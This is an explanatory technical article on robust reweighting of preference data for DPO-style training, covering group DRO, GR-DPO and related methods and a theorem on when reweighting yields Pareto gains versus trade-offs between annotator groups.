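# When Robust Reweighting of Preference Data Helps Every Group and When It Trades One Against Another

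## Preference data, groups and what counts as a gain for everyone

After training a language model to predict text and follow instructions, developers of chat assistants usually tune it on human choices. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like those picked. The usual method pools all these choices and minimizes the average error over them, so the model can serve some groups of people, or some kinds of prompt, much worse than others. Robust reweighting is a family of training methods that give more weight to groups with high error, usually to make the worst group's error as small as possible. This can improve the model for every group, but sometimes it makes the model worse for the other groups.

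### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or a judge has marked as preferred. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one.

To turn choices into something a computer can optimize, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

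$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward advantage of 1 gives about 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives about 88%. Each response has a single reward, so when two people reliably disagree, the model can represent this only as a probability closer to one half.

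Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way of using preference pairs, fits a separate reward model to the choices and then trains the language model to score well on it without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the two steps into one. They wrote the reward in terms of the language model that is optimal for it. A leftover term, which is expensive to compute, depends only on the prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, the DPO loss, which for one pair is

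$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ stands for the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. The loss depends on how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, and it shrinks as this difference grows. The constant β sets how closely the objective holds the model to the reference, and a smaller β allows the model to move further. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.693.

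Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs whose implied rewards are in the wrong order. DPO therefore already weights each pair by its own error, regardless of which group the pair belongs to.

### Groups, and how pooled training fails them

A group is a labelled part of the preference data, and the label can be almost anything a developer records. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced a group-robust version of DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They built pairs from opinion surveys in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 items per country, and note that the same method applies to topics such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers people who live in 38 countries and were born in 75, although 99% of its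 text is in English. Other groups are partly or wholly artificial. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 500,000 pairs to match the survey answers of 2,000 real respondents in 20 countries. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play annotators with assigned tastes.

The choice of group label limits what researchers can later claim. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses that expressed different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. A gain for "France" is an average gain across the French annotators, and many of them may be worse off.

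Pooled training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Written by group, that is

$$L_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\, L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$, $n_g$ its number of pairs and $N$ the total. A group with 5% of the pairs carries 5% of the weight, so a large improvement for it can count for less than a slight one for the majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured what this does when groups also differ in taste. They trained a single reward model on pairs from two sets of simulated users and varied the ratio between them. The model ordered 70.4% of the second group's test pairs correctly at a ratio of 1 to 1, 48.8% at 2 to 1, and 42% at 10 to 1, while accuracy for the majority stayed above 71%. Scarcity alone cannot explain a score of 42%, because random guessing would be right about half the time. The reward model had learned the majority's taste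 and was applying it to everyone. This is consistent with the mathematics, since minimizing the pooled loss gives the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. If 90% of the data comes from people who pick a response 80% of the time, and 10% from people who pick it 20% of the time, the fitted probability is 74%.

The language models trained on such rewards showed the same pattern. In three pairs of simulated groups, with a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, a GPT-4 judge with the minority's tastes preferred the tuned model's responses to the starting model's only 45% to 46% of the time. That would mean preference training left the minority worse off than no preference training. The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points. But the drop appears in all three pairs, which makes the trend more convincing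 than any single figure.

Groups of equal size can differ in difficulty. In the five-country data, two groups already lagged before preference training, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the underlying language model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty of individual pairs to the reference model. The more strongly it favours the rejected response, the more training has to change the model before it ranks the preferred response higher. The hard pairs they inspected were also much longer and had more ambiguous labels than the easy ones.

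Label noise is harder to repair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes it to subjectivity, inconsistent or irrational choices, and annotators who judge the same pair differently at different times, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove it. If one group's labels are noisier than another's, that group's loss stays high however good the model is, and a method that puts weight on high loss will keep putting weight on that group.

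If an annotator wants an answer that nobody generated, the data doesn't record that preference, and reweighting cannot recover it. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to an everyday prompt in the ordinary way, the set contained at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised that to 60%.

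### Pareto gains, trade-offs and levelling down

A Pareto gain, a term from economics, is a change that leaves no group worse off and makes at least one better off, on a stated measure. A trade-off helps one group and harms another. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results from which no Pareto gain is possible. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) apply the same idea to group losses, placing a model on the front if every other model either does at least as badly for all groups or does strictly worse for at least one.

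The invented figures below show the percentage of unseen pairs that a model ranks correctly, for a large group A and a small group B.

| Result | Group A (900 pairs) | Group B (100 pairs) | Gap | Average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72 | 58 | 14 | 70.6 |
| Reweighting: Pareto gain | 73 | 64 | 9 | 72.1 |
| Reweighting: trade-off | 68 | 64 | 4 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting: levelling down | 60 | 58 | 2 | 59.8 |

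The worst group scores 64 in both the Pareto gain and the trade-off, so readers cannot tell which occurred if a paper reports only that score. The gap between the groups is even more misleading, because it is smallest in the one row where neither group gained. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down: the better-served group loses performance, which narrows the gap without helping the other group. Robust reweighting minimizes the worst group's loss rather than the gap, so its objective does not reward levelling down. Methods that penalize unfairness directly are more prone to it. Tanji and colleagues added such a penalty to a simple classifier on three samples of employment data, with men and women as the groups, and the results moved well off the Pareto front as they varied the penalty's strength.

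Whether a result lies on the front depends on what other results are achievable. If no training run could produce the second row of the table, pooled training and the trade-off would both be on the front, and choosing between them would mean deciding which group to favour. If some run can produce it, both are inefficient, and group A loses four points unnecessarily when the developer accepts the trade-off.

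### Four measures of a gain

Studies of preference training report gains on at least four measures. Training loss is the loss on the pairs used to train the model, and held-out loss is the loss on pairs left out of training. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to that of an opponent, often the model's own starting version. Some papers also report "reward accuracy", the share of pairs on which training raised the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected one. This is easier to achieve than ranking accuracy on pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order.

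DPO loss can fall without much improvement in ranking accuracy, because the loss measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, while accuracy depends on where the model ends up. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a standard set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. When its held-out loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from pairs that were already ranked correctly.

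With two groups, the same mechanism can produce a gain on one measure and a trade-off on another. In this example β is 1, so a pair's loss is ln(1 + 1/m), where m is the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Group A has two unseen pairs, one hard and one easy. On the hard pair, the reference model gave the rejected response twice the probability of the preferred one, so the ranking is right only if m is at least 2. On the easy pair, the reference model already ranked the responses correctly.

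Pooled training reaches m = 3 on both of group A's pairs and ranks both correctly, with an average loss of 0.288. Reweighting changes m to 1.8 on the hard pair and 9 on the easy one. This lowers the average loss to 0.274, but the model now ranks the hard pair incorrectly. Group B has a single pair, which is as hard as A's hard pair. Reweighting raises its m from 1.5 to 3, which cuts the loss from 0.511 to 0.288 and corrects the ranking. Both groups therefore improve on held-out loss, but A's ranking accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while B's rises from zero to 100%.

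Win rate is a further complication because it is measured on text the model writes, not on text in the dataset. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both which responses people prefer and how often the model produces them. It also shows that lowering the DPO loss need not raise win rate, because training can widen the margin on the pairs in the data while shifting probability toward poor responses that the data never covered. Chen and colleagues found that win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but that win rate later fell while accuracy kept rising and held-out loss kept falling.

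The mismatch is large in practice. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of one model family under many combinations of learning rate and β. On chat benchmarks scored by a judge model, the combination with the lowest held-out loss was, on average, 62% of the way from the best to the worst, and at the smallest size it was the worst. This is partly an artefact, because β changes the scale of the loss, but even with β fixed, the rank correlation between low loss and good benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. These scores are for the population as a whole. Measuring a single group's win rate also requires a judge that reflects that group's preferences, and most automatic judges are general-purpose models.

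The question is when giving poorly served groups more weight yields a Pareto gain over pooled training, and when it only moves loss from one group to another, on a measure chosen in advance. Such a gain can come from five sources: training that stopped before the model had learned the data, better generalization to unseen pairs, group gradients that point in similar directions, spare capacity in the model, and preferences compatible enough for one model to satisfy.

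## How robust reweighting shifts training toward poorly served groups

Pooled training fixes each group's weight at its share of the data, while robust reweighting adjusts the weights during training. The standard method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), became popular in image and text classification after a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues adapted it to preference pairs.

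### The worst-group objective as a game

Group DRO looks for the model whose worst-served group does as well as possible. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average loss of model $\pi$ on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are at least zero and sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when the worst group has all the weight. The right-hand form is easier to train with, because weights can move gradually while a maximum jumps from one group to another.

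Robust reweighting can also be described as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the model to make the weighted loss small and the other picks the group weights to make it large. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. All the weight is therefore on groups tied for the highest loss, since the second player could otherwise raise the weighted loss by moving weight from a lower-loss group to a higher-loss one.

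The objective depends only on the highest group loss. Suppose two models both have a worst-group loss of 0.5, but the other group's loss is 0.1 under the first model and 0.4 under the second. The objective ranks them equally, although the first is a Pareto improvement over the second. Minimizing the worst loss therefore protects a well-served group only once its loss has risen to match the worst.

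Ramesh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if training changes only the last layer of the language model and the reference model is uniform, because the loss is then convex in the trained parameters. The proof does not extend to training the whole network. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same worst-group idea to a separate reward model for each group.

### The GR-DPO update, step by step

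GR-DPO is the worst-group objective with the DPO loss. Its algorithm alternates between the two players, and each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with probability equal to its share of the data, and draw one preference pair from it.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ the total number of pairs and $N_g$ the number in the group.
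3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for how rarely the algorithm draws from small groups. A group with 5% of the data is drawn in about one step out of twenty, and the factor makes the logarithm of its weight change twenty times as much in that step as it would otherwise. On average, the logarithm of each group's weight therefore rises by $\eta L_g$ per step before renormalization, regardless of the group's size.

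Suppose two groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, the step size is 0.5, the starting weights are equal, and the algorithm updates both weights every round. In the first round it multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and the second by $e^{0.45} = 1.57$. Renormalizing then gives the second group a weight of 1.57/(1.22 + 1.57), or 0.56. If the losses stayed fixed, the weights would continue as follows.

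| Rounds | Weight of group with loss 0.4 | Weight of group with loss 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In real training the losses change, and the extra weight should bring the second group's loss down. But the weights depend on accumulated loss, so they lag behind changes in the losses. If the two losses became equal after round five, the second group would keep its weight of 0.78, because equal losses multiply both weights by the same factor. Its weight would start to fall only once the first group's loss was higher.

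The group weight multiplies the weight DPO already gives each pair. A pair has the most influence when its implied rewards are in the wrong order and its group has accumulated a high loss.

For convex, bounded losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the averaged model approaches the best achievable worst-group loss. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also doubles if the smallest group's share of the data falls from 20% to 5%.

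### Fixed and blended weights

A simpler remedy is to weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size and keep the weights fixed throughout training. Every group then has the same total weight. This corrects for differences in group size but not in difficulty, and if the groups are equally large, it is identical to pooled training.

Ramesh and colleagues also propose a blend of average and worst-group loss, because they expect the pure worst-group objective to hurt average performance in some cases:

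$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g$$

The developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_g$ and the mixing constant $\chi$, which lies between 0 and 1. Each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, so it cannot fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, each group keeps at least a quarter of the total weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

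The table below applies all four schemes to a group A with 900 pairs and a loss of 0.4, and a group B with 100 pairs and a loss of 0.9. The last two rows use the weights from round five of the example above.

| Scheme | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of one B pair relative to one A pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Inverse group size | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Blend, χ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 16 |
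| Group DRO | 0.22 | 0.78 | 31 |

Under group DRO, 100 pairs supply more than three-quarters of the training signal, so errors in them affect the model far more than under pooled training.

### What GR-DPO and GR-IPO did in experiments

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups and 300 preference pairs. Each prompt was a point in a square, there were eight possible responses, and a vector of four numbers determined how much a group liked each response. One group's vector was (1, 3, 1, 3) and the other's was (3, 1, 3, 1). The model had to learn a single vector for both groups, which created a conflict because one vector cannot match both exactly.

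Besides GR-DPO, the experiments included GR-IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with that of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, which can push the model toward certainty about a choice that it saw only once. IPO aims for a finite margin:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

As before, $s(y)$ is the rise in a response's log-probability since the start of preference training. A pair's loss is high if the margin is too small or too large.

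The experiments covered three scenarios. In the first, one group had 80% of the data and the other 20%, but both had the same kind of pairs. In the second, the groups were equally large, but one had pairs that were harder to tell apart. The third combined both differences. Over 20 random seeds, GR-DPO and GR-IPO had lower worst-group validation loss than pooled training in all three scenarios. Their advantage over inverse-size weighting was small in the first scenario, where the groups differed only in size, and large in the third.

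Other versions of the artificial data gave less consistent results. When the two groups shared the same features and differed only in how they valued them, GR-IPO merely matched inverse-size weighting in the first scenario. In the other two scenarios, it had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO but chose worse responses for the worst-served group, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. All these comparisons use the worse of the two groups' scores, so we can't tell from them how the better-served group fared.

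The test on real opinions used the five-country data from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. The preferred response was a country's most common answer to each question, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Each prompt named the country, so one model could give different answers for different countries. Ramesh and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on the most common answers, then trained it with either IPO or GR-IPO, using five seeds for each.

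GR-IPO had a lower worst-group test loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO. It shifted weight away from groups 1, 3 and 4 and toward groups 2 and 5, the two that lagged before preference training. The paper reports its results by group number. If the numbers follow the order of its country list, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so in that case inverse-size weighting would have lowered the weight of a group that needed more.

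The loss gap between the best and worst groups also narrowed. But Ramesh and colleagues do not state whether groups 1, 3 and 4 did better or worse than under IPO, so the experiment supports only a claim about the worst-served group.

Two features of the set-up weaken even that claim. The test set was a tenth of the data, or roughly 31 to 71 items per country, so one item in the smallest group changes accuracy by about three percentage points. The tuned learning rate was also twice as high for GR-IPO as for IPO. Since the factor $\alpha_g N/N_g$ averages one over the random draws, the weights do not cancel this difference, and some of the improvement could come from larger training steps.

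Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. This follows from the update rule, which keeps the weights equal when the groups' losses are equal. If the groups are also the same size, training with equal weights is the same as training on the pooled data.

### Groups with noisy labels

The update responds in the same way to noisy labels and to a lack of training, since both keep a group's loss high. Suppose 20% of the labels in a group are flipped at random, and the model cannot simply memorize them. Its best option is to predict each recorded choice with a probability of 80%, which gives an average loss of

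$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.50$$

Suppose a second group has clean labels and has already reached a loss of 0.1. With the step size of 0.5 used above and equal starting weights, the noisy group has 98% of the weight after 20 rounds. But at the noisy group's minimum loss, its average gradient is zero because the correct and flipped labels pull the model in opposite directions and cancel out. The extra weight therefore adds only random movement, while the clean group, which could still improve, has almost no influence.

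*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) produced this failure in a small classification experiment. A linear model was trained on three groups: 450 examples with 20% of the labels flipped, 450 clean examples, and a clean minority of 100. The noisy group always had the highest loss, so group DRO trained on it alone and gave no weight to the minority, the kind of group that robust training is supposed to protect.

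On test data without label noise, group DRO's worst-group loss was 0.35. An alternative that favours the group whose update most reduces the average loss across all groups had a worst-group loss of 0.25. The parameters that group DRO learned also varied about six times as much between runs as the alternative's.

Very small groups cause a similar problem. In another experiment, one of the three groups had only two training examples, and group DRO gave it half the weight. Group DRO's worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative. These experiments used simple models on classification tasks, but the weight update works the same way on preference pairs.

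One remedy is to compare each group's loss with what is achievable for that group. The data-mixing method DoReMi does this by using the excess over a reference model's loss. Another remedy is to limit how far the weights can move. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and Diakonikolas, 2026) analyses group DRO with an optional penalty on weights that stray from uniform. It gives an efficient algorithm whose result is within a constant factor of the best possible, even if some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The proof covers a single artificial neuron with squared loss, which is far simpler than a language model.

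### Bounded weights in STaR-DRO

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) changes how group losses become training weights. The method tracks a running average of each group's loss, so that one unusual batch has little effect, and divides it by the average across the groups in the current batch. A modified update can set a group's weight to exactly zero, whereas the exponential update always leaves it slightly positive.

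The last step converts these weights into multipliers on the training loss. A group with an equal share of the weight or less has a multiplier of 1. For larger shares, the multiplier rises toward a ceiling, which Fodeh and colleagues set between 10 and 30. With nine groups, a ceiling of 10 and their other settings, a group with 30% of the weight has a multiplier of about 3.8.

This method emphasizes hard groups but also reduces the influence of easier ones, because it divides the batch's loss by the sum of the multipliers. Fodeh and colleagues say it does not suppress easier groups, which is only partly true. If half the examples in a batch have a multiplier of 3.8 and the rest have 1, the easier half gets 21% of the weight in the average loss instead of 50%. The ceiling only limits how much influence an easy group can lose. A group with noisy labels would still gain weight, since a running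 average cannot separate noise from difficulty, though the ceiling would limit the damage.

In the STaR-DRO experiments, models were fine-tuned to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, not trained on preference data. The groups were nine types of communication. Across eight models and nine groups, STaR-DRO lowered validation loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning in 70 of 72 cases. Both exceptions came from Gemma-2-9B, where the loss rose by 9.0% for one group and 3.3% for another. The other seven models had a Pareto gain on validation loss.

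The accuracy results are more mixed. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the nine types of communication.

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Fodeh and colleagues say STaR-DRO improved this score at all four model sizes, but the score fell slightly at the smallest. Standard group DRO lowered the score at every size except the largest. In the 3-billion-parameter model, group DRO reduced average validation loss for both rare and frequent groups, but the labels did not improve.

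The gains in validation loss may come from less overfitting rather than better balance between groups. The models made three passes over only 1,268 training sentences, so the baseline may have overfitted. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, also reduced STaR-DRO's loss for all nine groups in the model where Fodeh and colleagues varied it.

### Tri-level robust DPO

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses preference pairs and guards against three kinds of change between training and use: in the mix of groups, in the wording of prompts, and in the preferences themselves. To handle changes in the mix of groups, it reweights the groups but keeps the weights within a set distance of the training proportions. With a limit of 0.2 on this distance, the largest tested, a group with 3% of the data can get a weight of at most 23%. To handle changes in wording, it trains on numerical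 representations of the prompts that are slightly altered to raise the loss.

The third part assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be wrong. If $M$ is the DPO margin, including the factor β, the worst-case loss on a pair is

$$\log(1+e^{-M}) + \rho \max(M, 0)$$

The second term penalizes confidence. For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, the loss is lowest at $M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ and rises for larger margins, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With $\rho = 0.2$, the best margin is 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 80%.

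Jian and Yang tested the method on short social-media texts. They used a reward model that scored mostly for fear, and partly for anger, to choose the preferred completion in each pair. They clustered the texts into six groups, whose shares of the training data ranged from 40% down to 3%. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds. The "training mix" test set has the same group proportions as the training data, and the "equal mix" test set has all six groups in equal proportions.

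| Model and method | Average, training mix | Worst group, training mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, group weights only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all three parts | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO | 88.75 | 86.19 | 88.23 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, group weights only | 89.03 | 87.02 | 88.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, all three parts | 90.57 | 87.55 | 89.11 |

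The version with group weights alone is the most direct test of robust reweighting here because it includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. On the Qwen model it appears to have caused a trade-off. Accuracy fell by two points on the training mix but rose by more than one point on the equal mix. Both figures are averages over the groups, so these changes imply that at least one group gained and another lost. Sampling differences between the two test sets could account for part of this, although both changes are several times the spread between seeds. On the LLaMA model all three figures rose, by less than a point each.

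The full method did better on both models, but little of its largest gain came from group weights. On the Qwen model, altering the prompts without reweighting groups raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 83.77%, compared with 85.12% for the full method. Jian and Yang report only average and worst-group accuracy, so the average could hide a loss for one of the better-served groups.

Jian and Yang also flipped up to 40% of the training labels. The label penalty outperformed plain DPO in most of these tests, and at high flip rates it outperformed every other method tested when the flips targeted the pairs with the clearest preferences. But they switched off group reweighting for these runs and did not confine the flips to one group, so the results do not show whether the penalty would stop group reweighting from shifting weight to a noisy group.

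## Why new weights only trade off once training has reached its optimum

The experiments above produced some trade-offs and some apparent gains for every group. By a theorem from multi-objective optimization, if a model exactly minimizes a weighted sum of group losses, and every weight is positive, no other model in the same class can have a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. Pooled training minimizes such a sum, with each group's share of the data as its weight. Once pooled training has reached its optimum, reweighting therefore cannot reduce one group's training loss without increasing another's.

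### The theorem and its proof

One model dominates another if it is a Pareto gain over the other. Let $\Theta$ be the set of models that training can choose from, $L_g(\theta)$ the loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$, and $w_g$ that group's weight. Suppose every $w_g$ is greater than zero and

$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta} \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$$

Then no model in $\Theta$ dominates $\hat\theta$.

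Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose a model $\theta'$ did dominate $\hat\theta$. Its loss would be no higher for any group and strictly lower for at least one. Multiplying each group's inequality by its positive weight and adding the results gives

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta') < \sum_g w_g L_g(\hat\theta)$$

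But $\hat\theta$ has the lowest weighted sum in the class, so $\theta'$ cannot exist.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the losses, so it covers neural networks as well as linear models. It also holds for any positive weights. Moving from one exact optimum to another therefore either leaves every group's loss unchanged or helps one group and harms another.

With two groups, the same reasoning limits the price of a trade-off. Let $w$ be the old weights and $v$ the new ones, with more weight on group B. Let $b$ be the fall in B's loss and $a$ the rise in A's. Each model is the best one under its own weights, which implies

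$$\frac{w_B}{w_A}\, b \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{v_B}{v_A}\, b$$

If A has 900 pairs and B has 100, the ratio on the left is 1/9. Cutting B's loss by 0.09 then raises A's loss by at least 0.01, and by at most 0.09 if the new weights are equal. The inequality also means that $b$ cannot be negative, so giving a group more weight never raises its training loss. If an experiment breaks any of these limits, at least one of the two runs did not reach its optimum, or the comparison fails another of the theorem's conditions.

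### A worked example

Suppose a model consists of a single number $\theta$. Group A would like it to be 1 and group B would like it to be −1, with losses

$$L_A = (\theta-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (\theta+1)^2$$

If A has weight $w$ and B has weight $1-w$, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives $\theta = 2w-1$. The losses at that point are $4(1-w)^2$ for A and $4w^2$ for B.

| Weight on A | θ | A's loss | B's loss |
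|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 |

If A supplies 90% of the data, pooled training ends in the top row. Equal weights give each group a loss of 1, which is the lowest achievable worst-group loss. Compared with pooled training, B's loss falls by 2.24 and A's rises by 0.96, while the average loss over the data nearly triples, from 0.36 to 1. Equal weights may still be the right choice, even though they leave A with a higher loss.

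The same thing happens with preference probabilities. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) shows that the best prediction for a model with unlimited flexibility and data, trained on cross-entropy (the type of loss DPO uses), is a weighted average of the groups' own probabilities. Each group counts in proportion to its weight multiplied by how often the input occurs in its data. In the earlier example, a 90% majority picks a response 80% of the time, and a 10% minority picks it 20% of the time. Giving the two groups equal weight moves the fitted probability from 74% to 50%, which lowers the minority's loss from 1.14 to 0.69 and raises the majority's from 0.51 to 0.69.

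Martinez and colleagues also identify two cases in which the conflict disappears. If the groups agree on every input, or if the group can be identified from the input, a flexible enough model can give every group its own best prediction. The front is then a single point, and all positive weights lead to it. The second case applies to the five-country experiment with GR-IPO, where every prompt named the country. With enough capacity, data and training, reweighting would have changed nothing there, so any improvement it brought must have been possible only because at least one of these was lacking.

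### What the proof assumes

The theorem has three conditions besides positive weights. If reweighting really improves results for every group over pooled training, at least one of those three did not hold.

The proof assumes exact minimization. In the example above, a pooled run that stopped at $\theta = 2$ would have losses of 1 and 9, and a reweighted run that reached $\theta = 0.5$ would lower them to 0.25 and 2.25. If the weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, a change that harms no group can lower group $g$'s loss by at most $\varepsilon / w_g$, which can be large for a small group. For a group with 5% of the data, a pooled loss 0.01 above its minimum allows a reduction of up to 0.2, compared with a starting loss of 0.693. The section "Gains when training stopped before the data was learned" discusses this mechanism.

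Both runs must also use the same model class and the same information. If the reweighted run uses a larger network, or prompts that identify the group, it can reach solutions that the pooled run could not, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the weights. "How model capacity changes the outcome" covers the effect of size.

Finally, the theorem applies only when training and evaluation use the same loss and the same data, so it does not cover held-out loss, ranking accuracy or win rate. All groups can gain on these measures, for reasons given in "Gains on unseen data from shared structure and less overfitting". Fodeh and colleagues reported gains for all nine groups in seven of eight models, but they measured validation loss, so their results do not contradict the theorem.

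Ordinary training recipes don't cleanly satisfy this last condition. Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters to the objective, and that penalty counts as one more group in the theorem, so a different model could have a lower loss for every real group but a higher penalty.

### When one group takes all the weight

Worst-group training can break the requirement that weights be positive, since its equilibrium leaves no weight on groups below the highest loss.

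This leaves only a weaker guarantee, weak Pareto optimality. *Maximin Relative Improvement* defines a model as weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is strictly better for every group. An alternative could still help some groups and leave the rest unchanged. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the model of the world is uncertain, proves that every worst-case optimum is weakly Pareto optimal and that at least one is fully Pareto optimal. Others may not be fully Pareto optimal, because the objective depends only on the highest loss.

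Noisy labels could produce such a tie in preference data. If flipped labels fix one group's loss at 0.50, as in the earlier example, the worst-group loss is 0.50 whether a clean group's loss is 0.05 or 0.45. Exact pooled training gives the clean group some weight, so it would never end at 0.45 if 0.05 were achievable. In this case, robust reweighting can raise the clean group's loss above its pooled level without lowering any other group's loss.

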